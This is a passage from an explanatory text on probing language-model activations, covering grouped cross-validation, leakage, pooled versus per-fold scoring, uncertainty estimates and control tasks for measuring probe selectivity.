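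With enough data, a single development set can replace the inner loop. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, started from 50,000 ordinary sentences and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained the probe on 80% of this data, chose the layer and penalty on the other 20%, and tested on separate collections of sentences with grammaticality labels. On one of these, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with about 0.60 for the model's sentence probability. Since the test sentences came from elsewhere, the choice of layer could not have inflated this result.

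### A probe for five ethical frameworks

Some judgements do not fit into two classes or on one scale. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied which ethical frameworks models use when they reason about a moral question. The models had to reason in four steps, from identifying the issue to a final judgement. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each step and divided 100 points among five frameworks:

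- Kantian deontology, which judges by duties
- act utilitarianism, which judges by total welfare
- virtue ethics, which judges by character
- contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject
- contractarianism, which asks what rules self-interested people would agree to

The leading framework changed between 55 and 58% of consecutive steps, so a probe could not succeed just by learning one framework per scenario.

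Huang and colleagues fitted probes on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using the activation at the last token of each step. The probe has five sets of weights, and a function called softmax turns its five outputs into shares that add up to 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the labelled shares y_k and the predicted shares ŷ_k:

KL = Σ y_k log(y_k / ŷ_k).

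The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction. If the label assigns the five frameworks 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points and the probe predicts 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, only the first framework contributes, and the divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.115.

For each model, they used 350 scenarios for training, 75 for validation and 75 for testing. They split by scenario, so all four steps of a scenario were in the same set. They stopped training when the validation score no longer improved, which limits overfitting in a similar way to a penalty.

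| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all frameworks | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Typical shares for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe at its best layer | 0.123 (layer 63) | 0.137 (layer 17) |

About half of the improvement over equal shares comes from knowing which step it is, and the probe adds the other half. The labels describe text the model has already written, and the activation comes from the end of that text, so the result does not show that the model had settled on a framework before writing the step.

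The best layers are also only approximate. In Llama, 26 of 81 layers scored within 0.005 of the best, and in Qwen 14 did. Huang and colleagues appear to have identified the best layers from the test scores. Because so many layers scored about the same, this probably inflated the scores only slightly, but it makes the contrast between layer 63 and layer 17 less certain.

Training failed in 23 of Qwen's late layers, where the divergence was above 1 and reached 11.77 at layer 78, far worse than predicting equal shares. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation and draw no conclusions from those layers. One possible cause is that activations often grow with depth, but the study used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every layer. A rate that works for small activations can overshoot when they are large. Standardising the activations often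 prevents this. Without the comparison to equal shares, someone could have mistaken the failure for evidence that late layers contain no information about ethical frameworks.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that they do little computation of their own. Huang and colleagues chose them to test for information that is explicit in the activations, because a more complex probe may compute the answer itself. With the story about Tomas, a linear probe gets all four versions right only if the language model has already combined the two facts. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with at least one layer between input and output, can combine them itself, so a perfect score would not show whether the language model had done so.

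A nonlinear probe can also memorise more of its training data because it has more parameters. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units has 409,801. Control tasks can measure how much this extra capacity affects the results.

Nonlinear probes can detect judgements that a linear probe misses because the model does not store them along a single direction. If the aim is reliable detection, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the last step of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes each token's activation through a multilayer perceptron before an attention probe combines the outputs. For research on social judgements, a nonlinear probe is most useful alongside a linear one. If only the nonlinear probe predicts blame in new settings, the activations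 contain the information needed for the judgement, but the model may not have made the judgement itself.

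## Validating on groups the probe has not seen

Researchers usually test a classifier with k-fold cross-validation. They randomly split the texts into k parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the fold left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The score is meaningful only if the test texts are as new to the probe as the texts it will handle later. Random folds do not meet this condition when texts share settings or templates, or are near copies of each other.

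### How random folds inflate a score

Suppose the model's verdict is "blame" for 36 of the 40 stories in each of six invented settings, and for only 4 of the 40 in each of the other six, so each verdict occurs 240 times overall. With 12 random folds, each training set has 440 stories, about 37 from each setting. The probe can then learn that "freezer" and "insulin" go with "blame" and that "parcel" goes with "no blame". If it gives every story the usual verdict for its setting, it is right in 432 of 480 cases, and its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 90%, although it has used no information about what the character knew or did.

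This is an example of leakage, in which training gives a classifier information about the test cases that it would not have about new ones. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) describes the extreme case for classifiers that identify drones from short segments of radio recordings. All segments of a recording have the same label, so with random folds a classifier that only recognises the recording can make almost no errors, however badly it does on new recordings. A tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), *Model validation in machine learning*, gives a constructed example with 30 people and 20 segments of brain activity from each. Accuracy is 97% with random folds but 71% when one person is held out at a time.

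Paraphrases can inflate a score in the same way. *Refnd* (2026) found a similar effect in biology when predicting how well short protein chains kill microbes. Random splits gave the highest scores, and within them, predictions were much better for test chains with a close relative in the training set.

Splitting minimal pairs between the training and test sets has a less predictable effect: it can raise or lower the score, depending on how often the two verdicts in a pair agree. If both freezer stories have the verdict "blame" and one is in the training set, the probe can get the other right because it resembles the first, but if the verdicts differ, the same resemblance leads the probe to the wrong answer.

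### Leave-one-group-out validation

Leave-one-group-out validation replaces the random folds with whole groups, which in this example are settings. It is the outer loop of the nested procedure described earlier. Researchers set aside the 40 stories from one setting, tune and train the probe on the other 440, and score it once on the 40. They repeat this for each of the 12 settings, then report all 12 scores and their mean.

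The probe that recognises settings should now have a mean balanced accuracy of about 50% over the folds. When the freezer stories are the test set, for example, no training story links "freezer" or "insulin" to a label. The training sets are as large as with 12 random folds, so a lack of training data cannot explain the fall from 90%. Reporting both scores is useful because the difference shows how much the probe gained from familiar settings.

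Probes on real language models show similar falls. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's proficiency in a foreign language. Performance dropped by 37.9% on unseen collections of texts, which the paper attributes to the probes' reliance on cues such as language and topic. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for intent by holding out each of 29 data sets in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out data sets, compared with about 0.01 across five random folds. Accuracy varied little across the random folds because each contained the same mixture of data sets, so the low variation does not show how the probes would do on a new data set.

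The groups also have to be distinct. If one setting is a late delivery and another is a late bus, a probe can apply much of what it learns from one to the other. *Refnd* found that a common tool for grouping similar protein chains still left some closely related chains on opposite sides of the split. Researchers should therefore look for near duplicates across settings and merge settings that share many.

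Grouping also does not prevent leakage that occurs before the split. Baygin and colleagues describe a data set of 10,000 columns of random numbers with 60 random labels. Cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3% when the columns that best matched the labels were first selected using the whole data set, but 51.7% when the selection was repeated within each training set. The same mistake is easy to make with activations, for example by keeping the 50 of 4,096 entries that differ most between "blame" and "no blame" across all 480 stories. In a demonstration in *bioLeak* (2026), the folds were properly grouped by person, but one input was the share of each person's records with the positive label, computed partly from the test labels. That input raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92.

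### The choice of group is a choice of claim

The right grouping depends on the purpose. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the cases expected in use. Baygin and colleagues give the example of eye scans. If a clinic wants to diagnose new patients, scans of a patient's two eyes must be on the same side of the split. If it wants to predict the state of a patient's second eye after examining the first, it can train on one eye and test on the other.

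For the invented stories, the choices are as follows.

| Group held out | What a good score supports | What the probe may still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | The probe works on new stories in familiar settings | Settings, names, templates, writers |
| Setting | It works on new kinds of event | Names, templates, writers |
| Name | It works on new characters | Settings, templates, writers |
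| Template | It works on new sentence patterns | Settings, names, writers |
| Writer or source | It works on texts by new writers | Settings, names and templates that the writers share |

To show that a probe detects blame in general, researchers need to test it at least on settings it was not trained on, because it may have learned to recognize stories about a particular setting, such as a freezer, instead of blame. Yu and colleagues, for example, held out one of eight event settings at a time in their study of responsibility and blame. If the stories come from several language models and human writers, researchers also need to test the probe on stories by writers not included in its training data.

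### Biased answers and unseen social categories

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probe's results can depend heavily on the group. It trained linear probes on answers to BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. One question mentions a meeting between a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old and asks who forgot about it, without giving enough information to tell. An answer counts as biased if it follows the stereotype. Nine of the 11 question categories cover single characteristics, such as age, religion and nationality, and two cover combinations, such as race and gender.

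For Llama-2-13B, an older open model, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each category on four fifths of its examples. Each probe was more than 90% accurate on the remaining fifth, but less than 80% accurate on other categories. These results suggest that the probes work well on new questions in a familiar category but less well on new categories. A label such as "probe for social bias" would hide this difference.

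Another probe, trained on all the categories together, scored above 90% in every one. Li and colleagues describe this as robust generalisation. However, the training data included examples from every category, so the result does not show how well the probe would work on an unseen one. To test that, they would have had to train 11 more probes, each without one category. Even then, leaving out "race" alone would not have kept all questions about race out of the training data, because they also occur in the two combined categories.

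Li and colleagues also computed a direction for each category from the difference between biased and unbiased answers, and the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.90. The lower scores on other categories therefore do not show that each category has its own direction. A probe could have the right direction but the wrong cut-off if the activations of the new category are shifted as a whole. Its accuracy would then fall while its AUROC within that category stayed high, so reporting both for each held-out group is useful.

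The directions may be similar partly because they all reflect the choice of an option such as "Not enough information". Li and colleagues computed them from ambiguous questions, for which the unbiased answer is always an option of this kind.

### Crossed groups, one-sided groups and many groups

Each minimal pair is nested within one setting, so holding out a setting keeps its pairs together. Names and settings are crossed, because each of the 20 names appears in two stories in each of the 12 settings. Merging all groups that share a name or a setting would therefore put all 480 stories in one group, leaving nothing to test on.

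One solution is to hold out settings in one analysis and names in another, but neither analysis tests the probe on a new name in a new setting. To test that case, researchers can divide the names into four sets of five and hold out one setting and one set of names together in each fold. The probe is trained on the 330 stories with neither the held-out setting nor a held-out name, and tested on the ten stories with both. The remaining 140 stories have only one of the two and go unused in that fold. Covering all combinations takes 48 folds.

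A group may also contain only one class. If the model blames the character in all 40 freezer stories, the accuracy on "no blame" stories is undefined for that fold, and so are balanced accuracy and AUROC. *Latent Undertow* averaged the AUROC over only seven of its 29 data sets, the ones that had both classes. Recognising a one-class group also reveals the label of every story in it. It is best to avoid such groups by writing, for every setting, some stories that invite blame and some that don't. If that is no longer possible, researchers can combine one-class groups into larger folds that contain both classes, or report plain accuracy for them separately.

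Leaving groups out one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. With 200 writers, 32 layers and five penalties, an inner loop that also leaves out one writer at a time would fit 200 × 199 × 160 = 6,368,000 probes. Grouped k-fold validation puts several whole groups into each fold. With ten outer and five inner folds, the same search takes 8,000 fits. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used five grouped folds and kept all trials that shared a passage in the same fold. Some software also tries to balance the classes across folds, but it must never split a group to do so. Because each fold's score covers several groups, researchers should save the individual predictions and use them to compute a score for each group. If the groups are only 12 settings, leaving out one at a time is practical and gives those scores directly.

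### Pooled scores and scores per fold

After the last fold, every story has one prediction from a probe trained only on other settings. Researchers can compute balanced accuracy in each fold and average the 12 results, or pool all 480 predictions and compute it once. The two methods can give very different results.

A classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common class in its training data will predict the less common class in the held-out setting. This happens because the full data set has 240 stories of each class, so holding out a setting with more stories of one class leaves more of the other for training.

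| Setting held out | "Blame" and "no blame" stories in training | Prediction for all 40 test stories | Correct | Balanced accuracy in the fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "blame" | 204 and 236 | no blame | 4 | 50% |
| 10% "blame" | 236 and 204 | blame | 4 | 50% |

Within each fold, the classifier gives every story the same answer, so the mean balanced accuracy is 50%. Only 4 × 12 = 48 of the 480 pooled predictions are correct. The classifier correctly labels 24 of the 240 "blame" stories and does equally badly on the others, so the pooled balanced accuracy is 10%.

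A real probe behaves like this classifier when there is little to learn. An uninformative logistic regression predicts the share of "blame" in its training data, which is 46.4% when the test setting has much blame and 53.6% when it has little. AUROC does not help if it is computed on the pooled probabilities. It is also 0.1, because stories from settings with much blame get lower probabilities than stories from settings with little.

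Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the problem for test sets of a single item. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. With large penalties, which keep predictions close to the training average, the AUROC fell to 0. The problem can also distort the choice of penalty, because an inner loop that uses pooled scores favours small penalties. When they corrected the problem in a data set on complications of cancer treatment, the best penalty was much larger and the best AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.845.

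Their correction discards training items until every fold has the same balance of classes. In the invented data, this could mean dropping 32 "no blame" stories when the test set is a setting where blame is common, which leaves 204 of each class. Class weighting has a similar effect without discarding any stories. It multiplies each story's error term by N/(2n), where N is the number of training stories and n is the number with that story's label. The 204 "blame" stories get a weight of 440/408, or about 1.08, and the 236 others get about 0.93, so each class has a total weight of 220. An uninformative probe then gives every story a probability of 0.5 in every fold, and the pooled AUROC is also 0.5.

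Even with weighting, pooled probabilities come from 12 different probes, whose outputs may not be on the same scale. Pooling also gives large settings more influence. If one setting had 400 stories and the other 11 had 40 each, it would supply 48% of the pooled predictions but only a twelfth of the mean over folds. Baygin and colleagues prefer pooled predictions as the main result because anyone can recompute the scores from one table of counts. For a claim about new settings, the mean over folds is the better summary, since it counts every setting equally and the tilt does not affect it. Its weakness is that single stories can matter too much when one class is rare within a setting. If a setting has only four stories of one class, changing the prediction for one of them changes that fold's balanced accuracy by 12.5 points.

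A score below 50% can come from a cue that changes its meaning between groups, as well as from the tilt. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that saw only the wording learned to tell true from false statements that one number was larger than another. It then got every statement with "smaller" wrong, because the pairs of numbers that made the "larger" statements true made the "smaller" ones false. Published truth probes, trained and tested on the same two sets of statements, scored 7% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe that scored 7% has clearly learned something, but it looks more like the order of the numbers than truth.

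### The group is the unit of uncertainty

The 480 stories do not provide 480 independent pieces of evidence about new settings. If the probe misunderstands one freezer story, it will probably misunderstand others. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of stories, m the number per group and ρ the correlation between stories in the same group. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 480 stories are worth about 480/8.8, or 55 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 12, one for each setting.

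Suppose the 12 folds have these balanced accuracies, in percent: 96, 79, 75, 75, 71, 63, 63, 58, 54, 54, 46 and 38. The mean is 64%, and ten of the 12 are above 50%. A sign test gives the probability of at least ten folds landing above 50% if each were equally likely to land above or below it. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of results, 66 have exactly ten folds above 50%, 12 have 11 and one has all 12. The probability is therefore 79/4,096, or about 0.019. For nine or more folds it would be 0.073, so at least ten must be above 50% for the probability to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

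The folds are not quite independent, although the sign test assumes they are. Any two of the 12 training sets share 400 of their 440 stories. A chance pattern in those stories can help the probes succeed on several settings together, so ten successes are weaker evidence than ten heads in 12 coin tosses. Baygin and colleagues cite a proof that no formula using only the fold scores can estimate the variance of cross-validation without bias in every case. The p-value of 0.019 is best treated as a rough guide. A more demanding check is to repeat the procedure many times with shuffled labels, since the shuffled runs have the same overlap between their training sets.

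The sign test also ignores how far each score is from 50%. A bootstrap over groups uses these distances and gives an interval for the mean. Researchers draw 12 scores at random from the list above, with replacement. They take the mean, repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the means. For these scores, the interval is about 56 to 73%. Treating the 480 stories as independent would suggest about 60 to 68%, which is half as wide. The bootstrap interval is still likely to be somewhat too narrow, because it ignores the shared training data and 12 settings are a small sample of all possible settings. A fuller version draws the settings first and retrains the probes each time. If a setting appears twice in a draw, both copies must go into the same fold, or the probe will train on its own test stories.

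Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, give an example of how much the choice of unit affects the range of results. They measured how well a probe on GPT-2 Medium detected texts that the model had memorised. Each of seven texts appeared in 24 versions, each with a different neutral opening phrase. Resampling the opening phrases gave a narrow interval, from 0.184 to 0.203, while leaving out one text at a time gave values from 0.095 to 0.250. The wider range is the relevant one for a claim about new texts, and the 24 versions of each text add little evidence for such a claim.

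### A cue that every group shares

The same study shows what leave-one-group-out validation can and cannot catch. Rupa and Andy wanted to know whether a model's activations still reveal that it has memorised a text after researchers have trained it not to repeat the text. They paired the opening of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model had memorised, with a version in the same style that it had not, which had "explicitly denied" in place of "hereby granted". A probe trained to separate one such pair reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model tested, but it had learned only to recognise the tokens and nothing about memorisation.

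They then trained the probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the 24 versions of each text in the remaining pair, so learning the tokens of one licence no longer helps with another text. (Holding out strings also complicates control tasks, because a probe cannot predict a random label for a string it has never seen.) At the last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the probe's accuracy on held-out texts was 0.992. This seems strong evidence that the probe detects memorisation.

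However, the researchers had paraphrased every comparison text, and paraphrases may resemble one another regardless of the original text. To measure this, Rupa and Andy wrote a second paraphrase of each text and trained the probe to separate the first paraphrases from the second. The model had memorised neither, so the probe could not succeed by detecting memorisation. On held-out texts, accuracy still reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. They therefore subtracted this accuracy from the accuracy on memorised texts. The difference, averaged over layers, was 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.297 for Mistral-7B and 0.347 for Pythia-70M.

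Even this gap is not all due to memorisation. On a slightly smaller set of texts, the average gap was 0.323 for Pythia-70M and 0.188 for an untrained copy with random weights, so more than half of the gap can arise without memorisation. The evidence for memorisation is stronger in the later layers, where the untrained copy's gap fell to about zero while the trained model's was still 0.241.

Holding out groups removes only the cues that differ between groups. Suppose that in all 12 invented settings the word "careless" occurs in most "blame" stories and in few others. A probe trained on any 11 settings learns to rely on the word, which predicts the label just as well in the twelfth. The probe could score 90% on all 12 folds, the sign test would give a probability of 1 in 4,096, and the bootstrap interval would be narrow. Adding more settings written in the same way would make the result look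 more certain without removing the cue.

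## Control tasks and selectivity

Holding out settings still allows the same names to appear in training and test stories, so a probe could learn that stories about Marta usually end in "blame". A control task measures how well a probe can memorise such associations. Researchers give every recurring string a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels and measure its accuracy.

### Random tags for words

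Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the test for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an older language model with two layers. The probes chose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and were about 97% accurate. But most English words have one usual tag, so a probe could reach most of that accuracy by identifying the word and assigning the tag that word had in the training data.

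The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which applies to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. The inputs and the 45 possible outputs are the same as in the real task. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because they did not exist during its training. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

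| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to ten dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of ten units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer learns random tags far better. Its 0.1-point advantage on real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorize. The linear probe can memorize too, since it learned 71.2% of the random tags.

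Hewitt and Liang then tried to reduce memorising without losing accuracy on the real tags. Probes with far fewer dimensions did almost as well on real tags and clearly worse on random ones (last two rows of the table). Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero as an L2 penalty does, also helped, but only at strengths they had to search for. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input during training, was the most popular method at the time but mostly failed. It lowered the selectivity of the probe with 1,000 hidden units from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping the training early made little difference for parts of speech.

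Researchers normally use such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A narrow gap does not rule out memorising, because a memorised tag is just as useful on a test sentence that contains the same word. Limiting the dimensions has no effect on a linear probe with two classes, such as "blame" and "no blame", because it already depends on a single direction. The remaining options are to adjust the penalty or the number of training stories.

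Selectivity can be compared only between probes on the same task. In a second experiment, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control gave every word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7, which reflects the easy control as much as the probe.

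### Word identity in different layers

Earlier studies had found that probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech better than probes on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang also found higher accuracy on the first layer, but they found higher selectivity on the second. They added a control network that processed the same word vectors with random, untrained weights.

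| Linear probe on | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer predicts real tags only 0.3 points better than a probe on the untrained network, but it scores much lower on random tags, which means it has much more trouble identifying individual words. It probably gets more of its accuracy from something other than word identity, so the 0.3-point difference may understate what the second layer adds.

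The first layer's higher accuracy might then be due to easier access to the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the work for the Stanford NLP Group, describes the result as consistent with that explanation but not as confirming it, and says that the result "merely reopens the question".

In modern models, selectivity can change greatly between layers while accuracy changes much less. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. They trained probes for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its lexeme, or dictionary word ("walk" for "walked"). The control task assigned a random class to each distinct word form. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a linear probe for English inflection had 91.2% accuracy and 4.1 points of selectivity at the layer nearest the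 input. A quarter of the way through the layers, it had 97.1% accuracy and 51.6 points of selectivity. Control accuracy fell from about 87% to about 46% between these layers, probably because the vectors nearest the input contain little besides the word itself.

Across models and languages, selectivity for inflection was mostly 40 to 60 points. Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as close to zero, though it was often 10 to 20 points in the English models. They conclude that high accuracy on lexemes comes mostly from surface correlations. They also warn that the lexeme task has far more classes, which makes it harder and could explain part of the difference from inflection. Selectivity is also low because a word's form almost determines its lexeme. "Walked" belongs to "walk" in every sentence, so a probe can rely on memorisation almost as much in the real task as in the control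 task. We should expect low selectivity for any label that the exact wording almost determines, including a moral one. If "stole" occurs only in stories with the verdict "wrong", a probe can predict the verdict in those stories by memorising the word.

In this study too, linear probes were usually more selective than probes with a hidden layer, even where the hidden layer improved accuracy. In Turkish, however, the hidden layer raised selectivity in several model families, so a nonlinear probe can extract more than memorised strings.

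### Random verdicts for names and settings

A judgement probe has one label for each story, so a control task must assign random labels by a feature that several stories share. To test whether the probe can memorise names, researchers assign a random verdict to each of the 20 names. If Marta's verdict is "blame", all 24 of her stories get that label, including those in which she did nothing wrong. The activations, the layer and the split into training and test stories stay the same. One set of random verdicts can resemble the real ones by chance, so it is better to repeat the procedure with perhaps 50 sets and report the average. Templates and settings need separate control tasks, because a probe that cannot memorise names may still memorise sentence patterns.

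The distance between the string and the token the probe reads also matters. Hewitt and Liang's probe read the vector of the word whose tag it had to remember. In a story, Marta's name may occur a hundred tokens before the position that the probe reads, and the activation there may retain little information about the name. Low control accuracy at the last prompt token would then be due as much to this missing information as to the probe's limited ability to memorise. It also wouldn't show that a probe that averages over all the story's tokens has low control accuracy.

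Researchers often run a different check, the shuffled-label control, where they shuffle the labels across all 480 stories and repeat the whole procedure. Shuffling breaks the link between stories and verdicts, so a sound procedure should score about 50%, and a much higher score means there is an error. But shuffling doesn't give each name or setting a fixed label that the probe could memorize.

| Control | Stories that share a random label | What a score well above 50% reveals |
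|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | none | a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the layer by its test score |
| Random label per name | the 24 stories with that name | the probe can recognise names and remember their labels |
| Random label per setting, with random folds | the 40 stories in that setting | the probe can recognise settings and remember their labels |

With shuffled labels, the probe that recognised settings and scored 90% with random folds would fall to about 50% and appear sound, because each setting would have about as many "blame" labels as "no blame" labels. With one random label for each setting, it would score close to 100%, showing that it can score well just by recognising settings.

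Giving every unique text its own random label is essentially the same as shuffling the labels. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control from earlier experiments of that kind, which showed that large neural networks can fit pure noise. The random labels of the training stories don't help a probe predict those of new stories, so any probe scores about 50% on the test set. Subtracting this score from the real accuracy to get "selectivity" therefore adds no information, because the subtracted score is always about the same.

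### The highest score that memory allows

How well a probe can do on a control task depends on how many test texts contain a string that it has met in training. Suppose that there are two balanced classes and that r is the share of such texts. A probe with perfect memory gets all of these right. On the remaining share, 1 − r, the random label is unrelated to anything in the training set, so the probe is right half the time. The ceiling is therefore

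r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = r + (1 − r)/2.

If 60% of the test texts contain a familiar string, the ceiling is 0.6 + 0.2, or 80%. Hewitt and Liang give the same rule for words, where the second term comes from chance accuracy on words that did not occur in training.

The interpretation of a selectivity score depends on the ceiling. Suppose a probe for blame is 78% accurate on the real verdicts under two splits of the invented data.

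| Split | r | Ceiling | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names held out | 0 | 50% | 50% | 28 points |
| Settings held out, names recur | 1 | 100% | 74% | 4 points |

When names are held out, no test story contains a name from training, so control accuracy is 50% by construction. Any probe that is 78% accurate would then have a selectivity of 28 points, however many names it can memorise, so selectivity is uninformative here. The 78% accuracy does rule out remembered verdicts for particular names as the explanation, because the test stories are about other people.

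(The 50% holds exactly only if a separate coin toss decides the label of each name. Forcing ten names into each class would tilt the training labels against the held-out name, and control accuracy would fall below 50%.)

When settings are held out, every name in the test stories also appears in the training stories, so the probe could have reached 100% on the control task. It reached 74%, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy on the real verdicts differs from this by only 4 points.

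Many data sets fall in between, with only some names recurring. If a fifth of the test stories have familiar names, control accuracy can reach at most 60%, so a probe with 78% accuracy has a selectivity of at least 18 points whatever it has learned. Studies that report selectivity should also report r, so that readers can tell how much of the figure comes from the probe and how much from the split.

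### Could use names, or did

A selectivity of 4 points shows only that the probe could use names. In the control task, only the name predicts the label. The real task may have a better predictor, such as whether the character could have foreseen the harm, in which case the probe would not need names. Whether names would help also depends on how the verdicts are distributed across them. If the model blames every character in exactly 12 of 24 stories, the name does not help predict the verdict, and names alone cannot explain 78% accuracy, however well the probe has memorised them.

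Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, separate the two possibilities with a second control. They let two reasoning models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the activation at each token. They then copied each activation into another run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it was not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation and tested it on questions outside its training set.

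Activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to be labelled "recovering" than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by using only an activation's position to predict the most common label there. The researchers ran two controls for this.

- The origin control gives all activations at a position one fixed random label, while keeping the overall share of recovering activations. A probe can succeed only by working out the position, so this is a control task with positions in place of words.
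- The within-position shuffle takes the real labels and permutes them among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions recover there becomes random.

| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position shuffle | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can partly recover position. Position is of little use for predicting the real labels, however, since the shuffle's AUROC is close to 0.5. Most of the score must therefore come from differences between activations at the same position. The probe for Qwen failed on one task, about causal judgements, which can't be seen from the averages. Its AUROC there was only 0.524, which was 0.042 above the shuffle and 0.021 below the origin control.

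Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the penalty that they had chosen for the real probe. This measures how much the probe can memorise as they used it, whereas tuning the penalty for the control would measure the most that such a probe could memorise. They also applied probes trained on one task to the others, but omitted the origin control from those tests. The random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another, so this control is uninformative for the same reason as a control task with held-out names.

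Both controls can be applied to the stories. The random verdict for each name corresponds to the origin control. For the second control, researchers shuffle each name's 24 real verdicts among that name's stories. If the model blames Marta in 18 of her stories, 18 still have the label "blame" after the shuffle, but the labels no longer depend on what she did in each story. The shuffle must run across settings because each name has only two stories per setting, and shuffling within a pair changes nothing when both verdicts are the same.

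All the figures in the next table are invented, and settings are the held-out groups. The second row covers the case where the model blames ten of the characters in 18 of 24 stories each and the other ten in 6 of 24. Always predicting each character's more common verdict would then be right 75% of the time.

| Verdicts for each name | Real accuracy | Random verdict per name | Shuffle within names |
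|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 24 "blame" for every name | 78% | 74% | 50% |
| 18 of 24 for ten names, 6 of 24 for ten | 78% | 74% | 73% |

Selectivity is 4 points in both rows, but the conclusions differ. In the first row, the probe can memorise names, but this doesn't improve its accuracy, so the other 28 points must come from something else. In the second, names could account for all but 5 points of the probe's accuracy. It may still have relied on the conduct instead, since both lead to much the same verdicts. Researchers can test which it used by keeping 12 stories per name, six with each verdict. This discards half the data, but the names no longer help predict the verdict. They can also hold out names, or swap them in the test stories and check whether the predictions change.

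### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the model encodes a property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

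I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, which is one bit for two equally common classes, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe may not use all the information the activation carries about the label, so on unlimited test data its estimate of that information is either correct or too low. On this view, researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate.

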